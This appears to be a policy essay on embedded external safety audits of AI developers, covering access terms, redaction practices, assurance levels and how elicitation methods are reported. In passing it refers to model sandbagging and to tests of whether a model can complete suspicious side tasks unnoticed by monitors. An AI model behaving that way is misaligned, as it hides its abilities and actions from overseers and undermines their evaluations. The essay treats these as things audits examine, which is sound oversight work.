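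OpenAI can refuse Apollo Research information on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones. The IP exception could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator is there to examine. But Apollo's terms, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, do not allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether its employees' statements are published. If an engineer mentioned that the team had abandoned a promising elicitation method after a day, an auditor under this rule would need to find the training records or ask the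 company to confirm an embarrassing fact before publishing it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about its conditions:

- Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI reviews and approves the Transluce staff who take part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
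- Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will report what it asked for, what it got and how this affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce will examine at least one model that is for internal use only. If that model turned out to be the most worrying of the group, the committee would learn of it, but the public would not hear about it from Transluce. A longer assessment of about eight weeks should follow in early 2027.

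### Whether the programmes cover dangerous capabilities

None of OpenAI's four agreements covers eliciting dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's task includes elicitation experiments, but these are meant to bring out misaligned behaviour.

Misaligned behaviour is a separate subject from help with weapons, because it concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A perfectly obedient model could give excellent help with a pathogen once its refusals were removed, and Apollo Research would have no reason to fault it in its assessment. But if Apollo Research found sandbagging, OpenAI's capability results would be much harder to believe.

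Anthropic's arrangement with METR is broad enough to include elicitation, since METR can assess the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. But METR's November assessment was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. SecureBio needs permission to publish and is in the tier with the narrowest access, even though it knows far more than METR about biological weapons and is better qualified to judge a biological elicitation method. Anthropic could fix this mismatch by letting a SecureBio biologist join METR's team for that part of the work.

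Companies have less reason to exclude elicitation methods from an embedded audit than from an ordinary one, since the methods stay on their premises. OpenAI already plans to show embedded assessors training data, evaluation results and unreleased models. It could put its records of how it fine-tuned a model for biological tests on the same machines and let fewer people open them.

### The White House accord and Altman's pledge

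On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the commitment as partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says the signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. Under either description, a company could comply by hiring a firm to examine its controls from outside, without embedding auditors or showing them how it elicited a dangerous capability.

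OpenAI links its November agreements to the accord. thezvi finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. thezvi also points out that the assessments are short pilots and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

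Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use. This would be a serious gap in an audit of elicitation, because people often record failed experiments only in passing messages.

The agreement also covers only one training run, though OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. Mother Jones reports that METR wrote in October that people running independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

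OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI is giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but an assessor with deep access to a few systems can still lack an employee's freedom to look around and ask awkward questions, which is what made Altman's wording appealing.

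Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called the collaborations reasonable and welcomed them as a possible first step. The longer assessment with Transluce in 2027 will show whether OpenAI treats them as a first step.

### Commercial ties and small teams

Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reports. Accenture is large enough that one client's audit fees may matter little to it, but the joint business gives it a good reason to keep Anthropic happy.

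Anthropic lists among its requirements that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it has been discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR worked unpaid on an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

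Another reason to question Goodfire's independence is that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. This looks much like contract work to thezvi. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

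The size of the teams has also drawn criticism. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that this comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get teams of rotating examiners with decades of experience behind them. He argued that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents and would spend most of their time keeping up. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

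The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports Krell's point. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

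Apollo Research will have much more time. Six people working for four months amounts to 24 person-months, or six for each of its four areas if it divides the work evenly. That is still little time to study how a leading developer trains, tests and uses its models, but a small team is less of a handicap when the question is narrow. Six people could probably read the whole record of how a developer elicited one model's abilities in biology, and still have time to rerun the parts that looked weak.

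Anthropic's partial answer is to add more evaluators. It says it is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news on 1 October, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

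Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

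Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* says an internal investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their public letter. The company promised to go ahead with embedded assessors and said many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

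Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report that draws on AFP and Le Figaro, says OpenAI accuses the researchers of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. OpenAI and the researchers both seem to accept that contact with outsiders played a part in the firings, but they disagree about whether it broke the rules. OpenAI has not made public any details that would let others decide.

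Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee now has good reason to be careful around an embedded evaluator. OpenAI's list of approved employees could help, since people on it know they are allowed to talk to evaluators, but it also means evaluators will mostly hear from people the company picked. Anthropic encourages its staff to be open with METR, but that won't protect someone who misjudges what they may share. A written rule on what employees can tell an embedded evaluator would protect them better and give the company something definite to enforce.

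All three researchers later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer.

### How much assurance the programmes can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The AALs are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe the access an auditor has when testing a model.

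| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point |
| AAL-2 | A fuller view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
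| AAL-3 | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

No one has officially rated the new programmes, but their published terms allow a rough placement. The summer pilot and most of OpenAI's agreements belong at AAL-1. They give auditors unusually deep access to internal material, but each covers only one system or one kind of evidence that OpenAI selected. Apollo Research's agreement comes closer to AAL-2 because it follows models from training through internal use. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the best candidate for AAL-2, since it covers incidents and company practices as well as models. Accenture's level will depend on how much access it gets in practice.

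None of them approaches AAL-4. An embedded evaluator can search every system the company has opened and still not know about one that remains closed. Redactions are a separate problem because they limit what the public can check more than what the auditor knows. METR may have had strong evidence for its November conclusions even though readers saw only a small part of it.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when one of those assumptions no longer holds. A finding that the developer had tried hard enough to elicit dangerous capabilities, for example, would lapse when someone published a better method. A team that stayed inside the company could then ask to have the test repeated, whereas Transluce's pilot will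 end after six weeks.

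## What auditors may publish and what readers can check

An auditor who has studied a developer's elicitation method usually can't publish all of it. Readers then have to trust that the auditor's account is accurate and that the developer didn't remove anything from it that would have changed the readers' minds.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating its researchers' work. It relied mainly on a survey, reporting that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the company's threshold. METR (2026) saw non-public details of the survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Outsiders could not have discovered this, and Anthropic had the right to block METR's review but did not do so.

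METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Readers can partly check that kind of evidence. Such evidence would help much less in assessing the risk from biological weapons, because few people try to make them and those who do would hide it.

### What to publish and what to withhold

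The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) sets out general principles. It is part of a series of posts by members of NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes. It recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default and explain the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends withholding dangerous datasets, findings that would help attackers, and enough of the test questions to prevent developers from training their models on them.

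For an audit of elicitation, these principles suggest roughly this division:

| Part of the work | For the public | For a few trusted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Number, subject, format, how experts checked them | The hazardous questions and answers |
| Elicitation | Kinds of method, attempts, token budget, hours of expert work | Prompts, training data and the gain from each method |
| Model | Version, and which safeguards were off | Details of how the safeguards work |
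| Results | Scores, uncertainty and comparison with experts | Transcripts of successful runs |
| Safeguard tests | Whether testers got through, and roughly how hard it was | How they got through |
| Limits of the audit | Time, refused requests, payment and redactions | Any hazardous details behind these limits |

The Canadian institute suggests describing how experts made and validated a dangerous dataset, and perhaps including some synthetic examples. Readers can then judge whether the test was relevant, though they cannot check the answers.

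Auditors can easily publish the uncertainty in their results, which is often useful. In the institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 85%, readers could see from the interval that the model might not be below it.

The network's ten members have also issued joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, under which evaluators should record each change they made to the elicitation, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they tried and dropped. Evaluators who tried to get around a model's safeguards should also record how. The Canadian institute would keep those methods from the public, so an auditor needs a full private record and a shorter public one.

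The guidance also recommends using separate questions to improve the elicitation and to measure the final score. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside a handful of questions for early experiments, then using 70–80% for improving the elicitation and 20–30% for the final score. A developer that tunes its prompts on the same questions it uses for the reported score may overstate the model's ability. Overstating a dangerous capability errs on the side of caution, but readers still need to know about it. A developer can say whether it kept the questions separate without helping an attacker.

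This guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out agents, expert assessments and attempts to break safeguards, and these include much of the most hazardous work. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

### What developers left out in 2025

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, lists what readers need to know about a chemical or biological benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

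OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. Seven of the criteria were not met by any company for any test. For example, no company published an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have changed its conclusion.

Some omissions made the results hard to interpret. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

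Small differences in method can matter too. On a virology test that asked models to pick one correct answer, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI reported its results, but OpenAI had stated which format it used, so others could later work out why the results differed.

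Reed and colleagues accept that a full account of elicitation might help attackers or competitors. They suggest that a developer give it to an independent third party, who would check that the elicitation followed best practice and say so publicly. In their scoring, a detail that a company withheld as sensitive could still count if a third party vouched for it. This approach would work well for elicitation methods if the third party says what it checked and how thoroughly. Readers would learn little from a bare statement that the method followed "best practice".

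The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It covered only three reports, chosen from the most detailed at the time, and the three researchers had helped write the standard they applied. They also thought reporting was improving.

### The terms OpenAI published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under these agreements, almost everything an assessor learns about the company's business, products and research is confidential, as are the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Assessors can use their work in non-commercial research and publications, but OpenAI must first review each publication and approve it in writing. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy.

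Confidential information also includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the planned publication date. This covers unreleased versions of a model, so results from an early version do not automatically become publishable when the finished one comes out. OpenAI does not release helpful-only versions to the public, so an auditor who used one to measure a dangerous capability would need OpenAI's permission to publish even the score.

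One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. It also exempts results that researchers obtained from the public version of a model and included in a non-commercial publication. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from more than one agreement. OpenAI calls them illustrative, so a particular auditor may have better or worse terms.

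The two-year limit is a poor fit for elicitation methods. A trade secret is, roughly, information that its owner takes care to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A method that elicits much more capability from a model could easily qualify, and auditors might then never be free to publish it. A transcript with a hazardous answer may have no commercial value, but it could be just as dangerous after two years. Auditors need a separate rule for such transcripts, like SecureBio's commitment to keep hazardous material out of public reports.

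### The edit to METR's gpt-oss post

METR had to submit its post about the gpt-oss review to OpenAI for approval. The passage about METR's request for clear criteria for High capability originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR agreed, left its conclusions unchanged and described the edit in a footnote.

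Readers know from the footnote what the missing text was about and why it was removed. Without the footnote, the post would have looked complete. OpenAI's stated reason for the removal had nothing to do with public safety. Readers still don't know whether the draft contained clearer criteria than the final paper or just different wording. The difference could have been interesting, because this was the one urgent request that METR considered only partly addressed.

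### Reasons for removing information

A developer might remove a passage to protect the public, to protect its trade secrets or to protect its reputation. Each reason deserves a different response:

| Reason | Example from an elicitation audit | What the public could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Expert demonstrations that taught a model a dangerous skill | What kind of training it was and how much expert work it took |
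| Trade secret | Software that improves the model on many kinds of task | Whether the method was strong enough for the test |
| Reputation | A finding that the team gave up on a promising method after a day | The finding itself |

Protecting a developer's reputation is not a good reason to withhold anything, and Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But a passage can be both embarrassing and useful to attackers. For example, a statement that a developer barely tried fine-tuning would embarrass the company and also reveal that the model may have undiscovered capabilities. If that statement were cut, readers could not tell which concern was the reason, but someone who had read it could at least say whether the official reason fits.

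### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

METR has given such opinions on Anthropic's reports about sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own might help bring about a later catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it considered four questions:

- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Does the stated reason fit?
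- Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Do any of them affect METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that the company had not quietly changed other passages. The redactions covered details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data. METR found the redactions justified on balance.

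METR asked for a public summary of one redacted point, which concerned how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between certain models. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power and some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed. Readers learned what kind of evidence METR had relied on without seeing the estimate. Auditors could do the same for elicitation, for example by reporting that the developer had shown them its gains from fine-tuning but leaving out the numbers.

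METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same tests to five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought the safety label should also mention operational security. METR also thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would not have improved public understanding much, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

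In the review, METR also published information about elicitation that Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic had tested whether a model can carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and had described one score as an approximate upper bound on what full elicitation could achieve. METR expected that more training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR published this and added that it now thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have undiscovered problems.

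METR dropped some other criticisms after Anthropic answered them in private. It labelled these "resolved by private correspondence" and didn't always say what the answer was. Readers have to trust METR's judgment that the answer was good enough.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out information that had never been in the report. It set the same limit in its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, which had no marked redactions but relied heavily on non-public evidence. A developer could therefore avoid redactions by writing a vague report from the start. Auditors reviewing elicitation should compare the report with the developer's records as well as with the unredacted draft.

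### Publishing the first version of a review

Anthropic revised its sabotage report after seeing METR's comments. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use the first. The second has two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones, among other changes. If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen a better report without learning how many problems Anthropic had missed by itself.

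An auditor of elicitation could follow the same practice. If a developer first reports a score from weak prompting and then adds fine-tuning at the auditor's request, the final report may be excellent, but the first version shows the developer's normal standard. That standard matters for models that nobody outside the company will check.

### Vetoes and silent exits

Anthropic could veto METR's spring reviews as well as redact them. METR said it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future.

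METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which companies had no general right to approve the report. However, a company could redact or anonymise its non-public information, and until it approved the use of that information, it could leave the pilot without public disclosure. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

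A company withdrawing from an audit without readers being told is worse for them than a marked redaction. If the company with the most worrying results withdraws, the report on the others will look reassuring, and nothing in it will show that a company is missing. Publishing a list of participants at the start would solve most of this problem.

The companies used their powers over METR's work quite differently:

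| METR's work | What the company could do | What it removed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, 2025 | Withhold approval | A comparison with an unpublished draft |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Redact or veto | The wording of one minor point |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Pilot with several companies, early 2026 | Redact, or leave silently | Various supporting details |
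| Assessment inside Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The number of redactions is a poor guide to how free an auditor was to publish. The heaviest redactions came after METR gained the right to publish without approval, but by then it also had much deeper access and so more sensitive evidence to discuss. An auditor facing a veto may also leave sensitive material out of the first draft, and that omission wouldn't count as a redaction.

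### What Anthropic's policy requires

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to publishing risk reports with some redactions, for example to protect details of its training methods and partners. Anthropic also "aims" to have credible outsiders review the reports.

The firm requirement is much narrower. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the version introduced in February requires an independent third party to review a report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". According to Anthropic's February announcement, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, reviewers get "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" to the report and publish their review. That access does not necessarily include the elicitation records behind the report.

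The July version ties "highly capable" to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably results from automated research. A model could give serious help with a biological weapon long before reaching that point. METR's spring reviews therefore seem to have gone beyond what the policy required.

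In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Zvi (2026), who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August risk report. He found the August report moderately encouraging, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, an assumption that a reviewer with full access could have tested.

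### Fuller versions for governments

A developer can also give governments a fuller version of its report than the public gets. The EU's AI Office already receives descriptions of elicitation from companies that sign the Code of Practice. The Canadian institute would let evaluators send details of how they got around a model's safeguards to its developer or to government institutes, over secure channels. A government that has both versions can check whether the public one is misleading.

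Even a network of government institutes may be too wide an audience for some material. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposed that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the other members, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. For a hazardous elicitation method, selective sharing is more sensible than sending it to all ten members, since each recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Members that don't receive the method could still get the score, the amount of effort, and the conclusions of an institute that had seen it. Trusted readers might also get different levels of detail, as in the tiered system for sensitive biology data.

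### A private channel between companies

Companies also have a way to warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025 and a February 2026 progress update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities. A private channel like this could let a developer tell its competitors about a new way around safeguards without making it public.

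The channel alone does not help readers or auditors check anything, but an auditor could ask whether a developer had received any warning relevant to its tests, such as news of a stronger elicitation method.
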